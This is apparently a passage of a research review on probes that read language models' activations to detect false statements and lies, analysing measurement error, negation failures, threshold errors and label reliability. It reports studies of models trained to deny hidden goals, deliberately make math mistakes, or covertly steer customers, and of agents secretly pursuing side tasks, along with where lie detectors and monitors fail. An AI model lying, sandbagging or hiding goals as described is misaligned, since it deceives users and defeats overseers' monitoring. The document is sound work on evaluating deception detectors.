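Another study suggests that changing the material between training and testing affects a probe's accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple factual statements and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. They did not select for questions the model half knew. Of the sampled answers, 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures mean that the probe accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.64. So a probe can do poorly on trivia answers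 even when the model knows many of the questions well.

### Noisy weights or the wrong feature?

A probe could also fail on obscure facts because it was trained on too few examples, which makes its weights noisy. The training examples may also be too similar to one another, in which case the weights can be precise but respond to the wrong feature.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found evidence that a probe can learn the wrong feature. They trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing whether models are truthful. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether each answer was correct averaged 63%. Noisy weights are a poor explanation for this gap, because they would also have lowered the probe's accuracy on the new TruthfulQA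 questions.

The researchers then trained the probe on more than 40 datasets, and its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, and the probe did well with an average of only ten examples per dataset. Noise in the weights, by contrast, would have shrunk steadily with more examples of any relevant kind.

These datasets differ in task and format as well as difficulty, so the results don't isolate the effect of obscure facts. They do show that a low score on new material is weak evidence about the model unless the probe's training was varied.

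Training probes on more difficult questions doesn't always improve them, however. Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Probes trained on MMLU itself generally ranked answers worse than probes trained on simple facts about topics such as cities and animals. One plausible reason is label mismatch, since the model presumably gets many exam questions wrong. This somewhat supports training only on known facts, as Gekhman and colleagues did, although the two groups of probes differed in more than how well the model knew the training material.

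### A separate signal for not knowing

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that models represent "neither true nor false" as something distinct, rather than as a point halfway between true and false. This challenges the simplest view of ignorance, in which the truth signal fades as knowledge declines. On that view, true and false statements move toward a common midpoint, and a statement the model knows nothing about scores near the threshold.

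Researchers tested 16 models on statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. Each of the three datasets contains true statements, false statements and statements about things the researchers invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." About half the statements contain the word "not".

Their three-way probe works as follows:

1. It reads the activations for every token in a statement instead of only the last one.
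2. Three classifiers each look for one kind of signal: true, false or neither. In training, each classifier finds the few tokens that carry its signal most clearly. Only tokens from the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia") can count.
3. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1.
4. A method called conformal prediction turns these into a set of possible labels that contains the dataset's label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with several labels indicates that the probe is uncertain.

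For comparison, they gave three ordinary two-way probes the same conformal step and counted a statement as "neither" whenever the result wasn't clearly true or false. The two-way probes still often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, which shouldn't have happened if unknown statements lay near the midpoint between true and false.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations contain a feature for truth and another for familiarity, and that true statements are more familiar on average because they resemble text from training. The simplest probe, whose weights are the difference between the averages for true and false statements, then gives each feature a weight of 2. With the threshold halfway between the two averages:

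| Statement | Truth feature | Familiarity feature | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about real things | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| False, about real things | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| About invented things | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The probe classifies every statement about real things correctly, but it rates the invented statement as more clearly false than an actual falsehood. Its training set contained only familiar subjects, so it could not reveal this error. With other features, the error could be in the opposite direction.

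Such scores could be very stable across paraphrases. On a set of unknown facts, a probe might therefore have high reliability and an AUROC near 0.5, which would make it look like a probe reading the wrong feature.

Two lines of evidence support the third signal. First, three-way probes classified statements much better than two-way ones, and the token-based version also transferred well to datasets it wasn't trained on. Second, the directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. A measure of how many dimensions the two directions span was 1.93 for the new probe, out of a maximum of 2. It would be near 1 if they lay on a single line.

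The comparison with two-way probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because their training data contained no "neither" statements. The transfer between datasets is better evidence, but every "neither" statement in all three datasets is about something with a made-up name. A classifier that detected strange names, rather than the model's lack of knowledge of a fact, would transfer just as well.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether their directions affect the model's behavior. They shifted activations along these directions and checked whether the correct continuation became more or less likely than a random one. The direction for "true" had a clear effect. They didn't report the same test for "neither", so there is less evidence that the model uses that direction.

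The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that invented entities are a substitute for real ignorance. Researchers still need to check whether models represent unknown, ambiguous and context-dependent facts in the same way. They suggest using real facts from after a model's training. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in this direction by comparing two kinds of "neither" statements and measuring how far a probe's boundary moves when the labels change.

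Half-known facts matter most for measurement error, but the finding is suggestive at best for them, because a real person's name may be familiar to the model even when his birthplace isn't. It would be useful to know whether the "neither" score rises gradually as a model's answers become less consistent, or appears only for names that weren't in its training data.

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

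If a probe scores badly because the model doesn't know the facts, telling the model the facts should help. A researcher could score each statement twice, once alone and once after a passage that contains the relevant information, with the same frozen probe. The causes make different predictions:

| Cause of the low score | Expected effect of supplying the fact |
|---|---|
| The model has no belief, or only a weak one | Score recovers |
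| The model has a false belief (label mismatch) | Score recovers if the model accepts the passage |
| Readout noise from wording | Score stays low |
| The probe reads another feature | Score mostly stays low |

Giving the model a passage that states the fact would separate problems with the model's knowledge from problems with the probe's readout, but it wouldn't distinguish weak beliefs from false ones, because the passage corrects both.

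Bao and colleagues ran half of this experiment. They trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks where the prompt contains the necessary information: multiple-choice science questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and summaries of news articles. The probes transferred to all three tasks and generally scored higher when the model was shown a few worked examples. A direction that tracks stored facts therefore also tracks, to some extent, whether a claim agrees with a text the model has just read.

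But they didn't score the same questions without the passages, so we don't know whether accuracy recovered or was never low. Also, the accurate summaries came from one collection and the inaccurate ones from another, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

Even a full version would need to distinguish faithfulness to the passage from accuracy about the world, because a model can faithfully follow a false passage. Bao and colleagues treat these as two kinds of truthfulness. A probe might also detect only word overlap between the statement and the passage. To rule that out, researchers could include passages that mention the same people and places but don't show whether the statement is true.

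### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Some experiments find more knowledge in a model's activations than in its answers. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, tested models on poorly known facts. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

The researchers compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's outputs: the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the model's estimate that a proposed answer is right. For every model and kind of fact, the probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any of the three scores did. The researchers call this gap "hidden knowledge". Relative to the best of the three scores, the gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

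One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The researchers compared six answers, two of them correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs by generation probability, in five by P(True), and in all eight by the probe.

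A general tendency to say "true" can't account for the gap, because every comparison is between answers to the same question, and the tendency would raise P(True) for all of them and leave their order mostly unchanged. A better prompt for P(True) might still narrow the gap. Under their definition, knowledge is hidden only if a probe beats every possible output score, and they tested three.

The study also shows that the internal signal is limited. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have given 44.3%. For about a fifth of the questions, a correct answer was available but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, in which case the model had no knowledge for the probe to detect.

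Villuri and colleagues give a reason to doubt such claims. They asked language models to write the conclusions of logical arguments, then trained probes to predict whether each conclusion was correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. With labels based on matching keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on new kinds of argument, and the probes had 0.86. With more careful labels from two other AI models, the classifier reached 0.95 on a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could identify many wrong answers from the text alone.

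The labels also mattered. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, but only 5.5% met the stricter standard. When a label depends on an answer's wording, a probe can easily predict it from activations, because they encode the wording. The probe then appears to detect truth, even when researchers test it on new arguments.

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to *Inside-Out*. Its answers, such as names of spouses and companies, are less likely to be fragments than written conclusions are. Gekhman and colleagues also graded answers by having an AI judge compare them with a reference, and they checked the judge against human ratings. But they sampled the probe's incorrect training examples at a high temperature, which can produce odd text, so the probe could have learned to prefer answers that look normal for that model.

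The strongest evidence against this worry is the 9% of questions where the probe ranked a never-generated answer first. A probe that had learned to prefer likely answers would have ranked these answers last. When the researchers added the unsampled correct answers to the candidates, the probe ranked the candidates perfectly on many more questions, while ranking by generation probability did so on no additional questions. The probe might still favor the added answers because of other visible features, since they came from a database and not from the model. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show whether such features explain the result.

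A probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers without finding any hidden belief. Suppose a model and a probe are both right on the same 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. On the other 40, the model is unsure but leans slightly toward "yes", which is right 20 times. The probe has a better threshold and gets 28 of them right. The probe's accuracy is 88% and the model's is 80%, yet the model never firmly believes one thing and says another. To distinguish this from a hidden belief, researchers have to look at how confident the model and the probe are when they disagree.

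*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two sets of linear probes on the same activations, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chooses. The probes for the model's choice were more accurate, often above 90%. If we treat the choice as a rough belief label, this is evidence against readout noise as a general explanation, because probes can accurately predict the model's answer from its activations. But the test is weak because the model computes its choice from those activations, so they must contain it by the last layer whether or not it reflects a belief.

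Hidden knowledge also means that belief labels based on sampled answers will sometimes be wrong, no matter how many samples researchers take. Yes-or-no questions may give more accurate labels, since P(True) revealed more of what the model knew than the generated answers did in every comparison.

### Failures under negation

The clearest evidence of systematic error comes from facts that models probably know well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The ranges cover three layers:

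| Test statements | Original wording | Negated | Negated, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

The probe's accuracy of 0.37 on negated facts is too far below chance to be noise, so the probe tended to get them backward. Correcting for reliability makes this look worse. With balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.37 corresponds to a correlation of −0.26. If the reliability were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be −0.37.

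Levinstein and Herrmann also argue more generally that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and that many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. In a shorter version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they list several such properties, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online".

A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would work very well on capital cities. But it would score nearly every statement about the birthplaces of minor painters as false, because almost nobody has a belief about where those painters were born. Researchers would see the gap between its scores for true and false statements shrink as the facts became more obscure, and could easily conclude that the model's truth signal was weak.

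A later study offers an explanation for the negation failure that leaves room for a real truth signal. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, argue that true and false statements separate along two directions. One works for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. In simplified form:

activation = truth × (G + polarity × P)

Truth is +1 or −1, and polarity is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. G is the general direction and P is the one that reverses. Suppose they are perpendicular, with lengths g and p. A probe trained on the average difference between true and false ordinary statements will point along G + P. Its scores are then:

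ordinary statements: truth × (g² + p²)

negated statements: truth × (g² − p²)

If p is larger than g, the probe classifies ordinary statements correctly and negated ones backward, which is the pattern Levinstein and Herrmann found. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels P and leaves a probe that works on both.

This may also explain why adding negations to the training data helped so little. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested scientific facts, their training set contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 others. At about 3% of the data, the negations would reduce the weight on P by only about 7%. Their probes were small neural networks, so this estimate is rough.

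Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates both directions. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was 94% accurate on simple statements. It also detected 95% of lies in a set of realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic regression probe. The researchers say they can't rule out that their general direction is a mixture of other features, which might not vary together in other kinds of text.

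Bao and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the language models. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. In the formula, g may grow relative to p as models improve. However, a probe needed only an AUROC above 0.5 to count as successful, so it could succeed while still doing much worse on negated statements.

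If this is right, the negation failure matters less for current models than it did in 2023. But a probe that handles negation can still fail on unknown facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included Bürger and colleagues' method among their two-way probes. Shifting activations along its direction affected the model's outputs almost as strongly as shifting them along the direction from their own method. But the probe transferred poorly between datasets and, like the other two-way probes, could not represent a statement the model knows nothing about.

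## What follows for claims that probes detect lies?

Detecting lies is harder than detecting false statements, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. This distinction hardly matters for well-known facts, since a model that says Paris is in Spain almost certainly believes otherwise. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and gives 30 false answers, 20 of which are lies. If a detector flags all the false answers as lies, two-thirds of its flags are correct. On 1,000 obscure questions, the model might give 400 false answers, of which 20 are again lies, and only one in 20 of the detector's flags would be correct.

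### Lies, errors and honest ignorance

Take a minor painter who was born in Odense, and a model that someone asks for his birthplace:

| The model's belief | Its reply | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Odense | "Aarhus" | A lie |
| Aarhus | "Aarhus" | An error |
| None | "Aarhus" | A guess |
| Odense | "I don't know" | A lie |
| None | "I don't know" | Honest ignorance |

A detector can't distinguish these cases from the text of the reply alone, so it needs information about what the model knows. A truth probe that tracks belief could separate the first lie from the error, because the model rejects "Aarhus" when it lies and accepts it when it is mistaken. The guess would score near the threshold, so whether the probe flags it would depend largely on readout noise.

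*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested truth probes as lie detectors on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the format of the training text, the probes flagged 65 to 84% of lies and 5 to 28% of honest answers. But Berger labeled the answers by the facts, so some of the missed "lies" may be statements the models believed. In five of six comparisons, the probes were worse at flagging answers that mislead without being false than at flagging lies.

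A lie probe can also respond to something much broader than lying. One probe for Mistral-7B, trained on facts and instructed lies, gave high lie scores when the model made up answers about things that don't exist, but also when it wrote fiction, simple code or correct answers to reasoning problems. Replacing "dollars" with an invented currency in one subtraction problem raised the score. The probe seems to give high scores whenever the model is doing something other than recalling facts, so a probe like this would probably flag an honest guess about an obscure painter. Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped the false positives on fiction but not those on reasoning.

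### Prompted liars and trained liars

*Did you lie?*, the June 2026 paper by Cooney, Africa and Irving, tests detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. For the prompted lies, they gave trivia questions to 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

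All four of their detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. More accurate labels for those models may explain part of this trend. If one correct neutral answer is enough to keep a question, a question that the model gets right half the time has an even chance of staying in. A wrong guess on that question could then be labeled a lie. This probably happens more often with weak models, because they are likely to half know more of the questions.

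The trained liars were 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately makes mistakes on math questions in English. The table gives median results for three detectors:

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
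|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that also reads the reasoning the liar wrote before its reply, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars.

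The two probes rank the trained lies equally well, but their balanced accuracies differ a lot. If lies and honest replies have normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe comes close to that, but the Apollo probe falls to 0.52, and a badly placed threshold probably explains much of the fall. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and those answers may score quite differently from denials of a secret.

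To test whether fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers gave the gender secret in a prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on this model's denials, so it can detect such lies and apparently lost much of that ability when the model was fine-tuned. The Apollo probe reached only 0.68 even in this test. Fine-tuning may have weakened the signal the Did-You-Lie probe uses, or it may have left the model unsure of the secret, in which case some denials are not lies. A reliability correction can't distinguish between these explanations.

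Cooney and colleagues also reviewed seven families of earlier models trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the belief they denied. For three of the families, researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of these models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers even about itself. Without special training, it falsely admitted to four hidden traits on 17.5 to 20% of questions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

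To check the beliefs of their own lying models, Cooney and colleagues discarded replies in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They then tested whether the belief affected behavior on new kinds of question. It affected behavior in 60% of cases for one Qwen model with a gender secret and 78% for the other. For 94% of new math questions, the math models reasoned about underperforming.

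This procedure is somewhat circular, as the researchers acknowledge. Researchers can show that a model is lying only if they already have a way to detect what it believes, so the test set leaves out lies that no available method can detect. The test set also favors the detector that reads the model's reasoning, because the researchers used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detection from a "strong hope". The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one of many auditing tools, even if it only detects something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach.

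A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and the detector doesn't flag the model's denial. If the detector is right 65% of the time on both lies and honest replies, the chance falls only to 35%. The best probe result on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, was a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. At that accuracy the chance would fall to 9%, which is still too high for the 95% claim.

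### A threshold error

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the averages for ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

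A threshold that flags 1% of tokens may flag a different share of replies. For example, long replies contribute more tokens to the pool, so several short replies could average above the threshold without moving it much.

This systematic error made the detector look better, whereas attenuation would have made it look worse. More calibration data wouldn't have removed the error. It didn't change the probe's scores, so their AUROC and reliability would be the same with either threshold, and a reliability correction could neither reveal the problem nor fix it.

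### When a lie and an honest denial are the same sentence

An earlier section described an audit of lie labels from Liars' Bench (2025), a public collection of 72,863 replies from four models in seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it asserts something that contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pressures it to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had balanced accuracies near chance on most of the datasets.

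The AUROCs vary much more. On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the benchmark's probes scored 0.95 on lies that the model was told to tell and 0.93 on lies about insider trading, but 0.41 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. When the model falsely denied knowing the answers to such questions, the probe scored 0.12, which is too far below chance to be noise.

Al Zami and colleagues trained the same type of probe on layer 40 of the model instead of layer 20, and its AUROC on these false denials rose to 0.936. But at the benchmark's threshold, it still flagged none of the 139 lies. The high AUROC doesn't show that the probe detects lying, because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916.

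The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. To separate them, the researchers built a "knowledge direction" from questions rather than lies, using 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denials after each question and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other.

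The table compares this direction with 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the score that 2.5% of the random directions exceeded. Only Llama and Mistral had a ready-made set of identical replies. The researchers rebuilt one for Qwen and used replies with the same opening sentence for Gemma.

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Upper edge of the random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
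| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

A baseline of 0.5 is misleading here because the random directions reached 0.733 on Llama. With 78 lies and 112 honest replies, sampling error alone would put only 2.5% of useless detectors above about 0.58. The random directions probably scored higher because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so almost any direction can pick up differences in topic.

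The knowledge direction meets this stricter standard on Llama and Mistral, and barely meets it on Qwen. It fails on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. Al Zami and colleagues consider the results consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows, but not proof of it. They built the direction from unanswerable questions, whereas the benchmark's questions have answers that the model doesn't know. On Llama, the direction also did not clearly outperform an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies, which scored 0.779. Some labels may also be wrong, because the questions come from WMDP, whose answer key Cooney and colleagues found unreliable.

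Judges without access to a model's activations can distinguish its lies from its honest replies better than chance, even when the replies are identical. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly all five times and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired each question with the same apology for not knowing, which counted as a lie if Gemma could answer the question. Three other language models judged which replies were lies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. One judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

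The judges were probably using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Among questions where the judges' knowledge status was the same, their separation of what Gemma knew from what it didn't was not detectably better than chance. A probe's scores could similarly depend on how hard a question looks instead of whether this particular model knows the answer. To test for this, researchers could compare the scores only on questions that are equally hard for other models.

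EleutherAI also applied five linear probes to a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and worse than chance on at least one other. A probe's success on one kind of lie is therefore weak evidence that it will detect another kind.

### Broader training on the same liars

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger and more flexible probes on a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. In these transcripts, the context or common knowledge shows whether the model's statement is false, so the labels don't depend on whether a particular model has learned obscure facts.

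The probes transferred well to two tests in which AI agents secretly carry out a second task alongside their assigned work. Their best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. These results are impressive for monitoring. But the agents' instructions contain the secret task, so the agents almost certainly know about it. The tests provide little evidence of how well the probes work on facts a model knows poorly.

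The more relevant test used eight models that deny having a hidden goal, including seven from *Did you lie?* The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on the one that makes deliberate math mistakes. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the two probes in *Did you lie?*, though the comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different sets of models and replies. It is still good evidence that the earlier scores were low partly because the probes missed a signal the models contained.

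The signal also appeared in the models' outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's.

The researchers trained the eighth model themselves. It steers customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the user was on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has the goal only in the first setting. If so, even a reliable probe won't reveal the goal to an auditor who asks about it in the wrong setting.

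The low score on the math model is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the habit when simply asked about it. When they put an example of the habit in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Yet Cooney and colleagues regarded the math models as their strongest case of a belief that carries over to new questions. Both may be right if the model can use the fact while doing math but not while answering questions about itself.

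### When the belief is in doubt

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. To label a lie, researchers usually establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues think this assumption can be wrong. When a system prompt told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, it generally kept to that identity under questioning. When a prompt instead gave it a more obviously fictional role, such as a secret agent, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself.

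Suppose a lie probe gives a low score to Gemini's statement that it is Qwen. The probe has missed a lie if the model still believes it is Gemini, and is correct if the model doesn't. A high score is just as ambiguous. If a benchmark contains many such cases, neither good nor bad results on it show whether the probe works.

Two obvious remedies still depend on knowing what the model believes. Researchers can try to detect any statement the model believes is false, which spares them from proving an intention to deceive. They can also train a false belief into a model, but they then have to check whether the training worked, using the same methods they would use for any other belief.

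Labels are less reliable when a model is unsure of the facts. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, recorded models' answers to neutral questions, applied pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. When another AI model reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, which tested whether models judge a user's message differently when it is presented as their own, 46% changed. Hopkins and colleagues note that a model with low confidence may switch answers because of the framing, without trying to mislead.

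Mistakes can look like lies even without readout noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and pressure has no effect on it. If researchers keep the question after one correct neutral answer, the model will still get it wrong 40% of the time under pressure, and each wrong answer will look like a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, which were language models fine-tuned to recognize lies, had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. They offer three explanations: the model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers, some supposed lies may be reflexes, and some prompts may have changed what the model believes. If either of the last two is right, at least some labels were wrong, which is the ambiguity that worries Smith and colleagues.

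The objection is convincing for individual doubtful cases, but it doesn't make every score meaningless, because researchers can estimate how much wrong labels would change the scores. The two probes in *Did you lie?* had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained liars. If a quarter of the supposed lies were honest and the wrong labels were random, the AUROC with correct labels would be 0.83. If half were honest, it would be 1. So 0.75 could come from a mediocre detector or a perfect one, unless belief checks rule out a large share of wrong labels. The reasoning that Cooney and colleagues required makes a share as high as half unlikely.

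Some evidence also suggests that models prompted to lie usually keep their beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompts to play historical figures changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but had little effect on its truth-probe scores. Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved the scores of outdated beliefs only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Training that made the model broadly misaligned moved the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities 28% of the way. These results are reassuring about many role-play prompts, but they rely on truth probes, so they can't independently show that those probes measure belief.

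### What a correction can support

A reliability correction can weaken a claim that a model has no belief signal. Suppose a lie probe has an AUROC of 0.55 on 100 lies and 100 honest replies about obscure facts, with a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.63. If the scores within each group have a reliability of 0.2, the corrected AUROC is 0.61, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.77 even if we treat the reliability as exact. The data are compatible with no signal and with a fairly good one, so a researcher should report that the test was too noisy to show whether the model has a belief signal.

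The correction doesn't show that a probe measures what the model believes. A probe that responds to the words "I do not know" would be extremely reliable, and its corrected AUROC on the Liars' Bench denials would be high even though it detects only the wording.

Correcting for measurement error also doesn't raise the detection rate of a deployed probe. The corrected AUROC describes noise-free scores, but a monitor has to use noisy ones. For the same reason, a corrected regression slope predicts worse from noisy readings than an uncorrected one. Averaging several readings would help, but this is harder for lies than for plain statements. A paraphrase of a model's reply is text the model didn't write, and the activations it produces may no longer match those from the original lie. Researchers can vary a follow-up question instead, though every version would still refer to the same reply.

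A correction can't fix a false-alarm threshold either. Suppose honest replies about well-known facts score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and lies average 3 points higher. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest replies. Now suppose that on poorly known facts the averages are the same but the standard deviation is 1.5. The same threshold flags 6% of honest replies and 67% of lies. Raising it to 3.49 brings the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but the probe then catches only 37% of lies, even though the corrected AUROC stays the same throughout.

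Detecting lies with few false alarms is already difficult on existing benchmarks. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated this way caught at least half of the lies on any model.

Finally, no correction can prove that a particular reply is a lie. A correction describes a relationship across many replies, and it is a reason for more caution about any single one. At a reliability of 0.3, a score 2 points above average corresponds, on average, to a noise-free score only 0.6 points above average. When lies are rare, many of a probe's alarms can also be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a probe catches 75 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 43% of its alarms are real lies. If the false-alarm rate is instead 6% for the half of honest replies that concern poorly known facts,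 that share falls to 18%.

### What a sound report contains

A sound report first gives the raw results, including the AUROC and the detection and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold, and describes the replies used to set that threshold. It then gives the corrected result with an interval, explains what varied between replicates, and makes clear that no deployed probe achieved the corrected result.

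A report claiming that a probe detects lies should separate its results by how well the model knows the facts. Useful groups would be facts the model consistently gets right, facts it consistently gets wrong in the same way, and facts on which its answers vary. These groups distinguish firm false beliefs from guesses, which the share of correct answers can't do. The report should also give the number of questions the screening removed, and the belief labels should come from different samples than those used to sort the facts.

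For each set of lies, readers need to know how the researchers checked what the model believed. A report can state how many neutral answers they collected, whether the belief also affected the model's behavior indirectly, and whether they tested the belief in the same context as the lie. If people or other models labeled some cases differently, the report should give the main result both with and without those cases.

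Researchers should measure the false-alarm rate separately on uncertain but honest answers, including guesses, sincere errors and true statements of ignorance. The neutral-prompt screens in *Did you lie?* and *Telling FIBS* make the lie labels more trustworthy, but they remove many of the honest guesses that would occur in ordinary use. Researchers could keep a separate set of these guesses, apply the same threshold to them, and report how many the probe flags.
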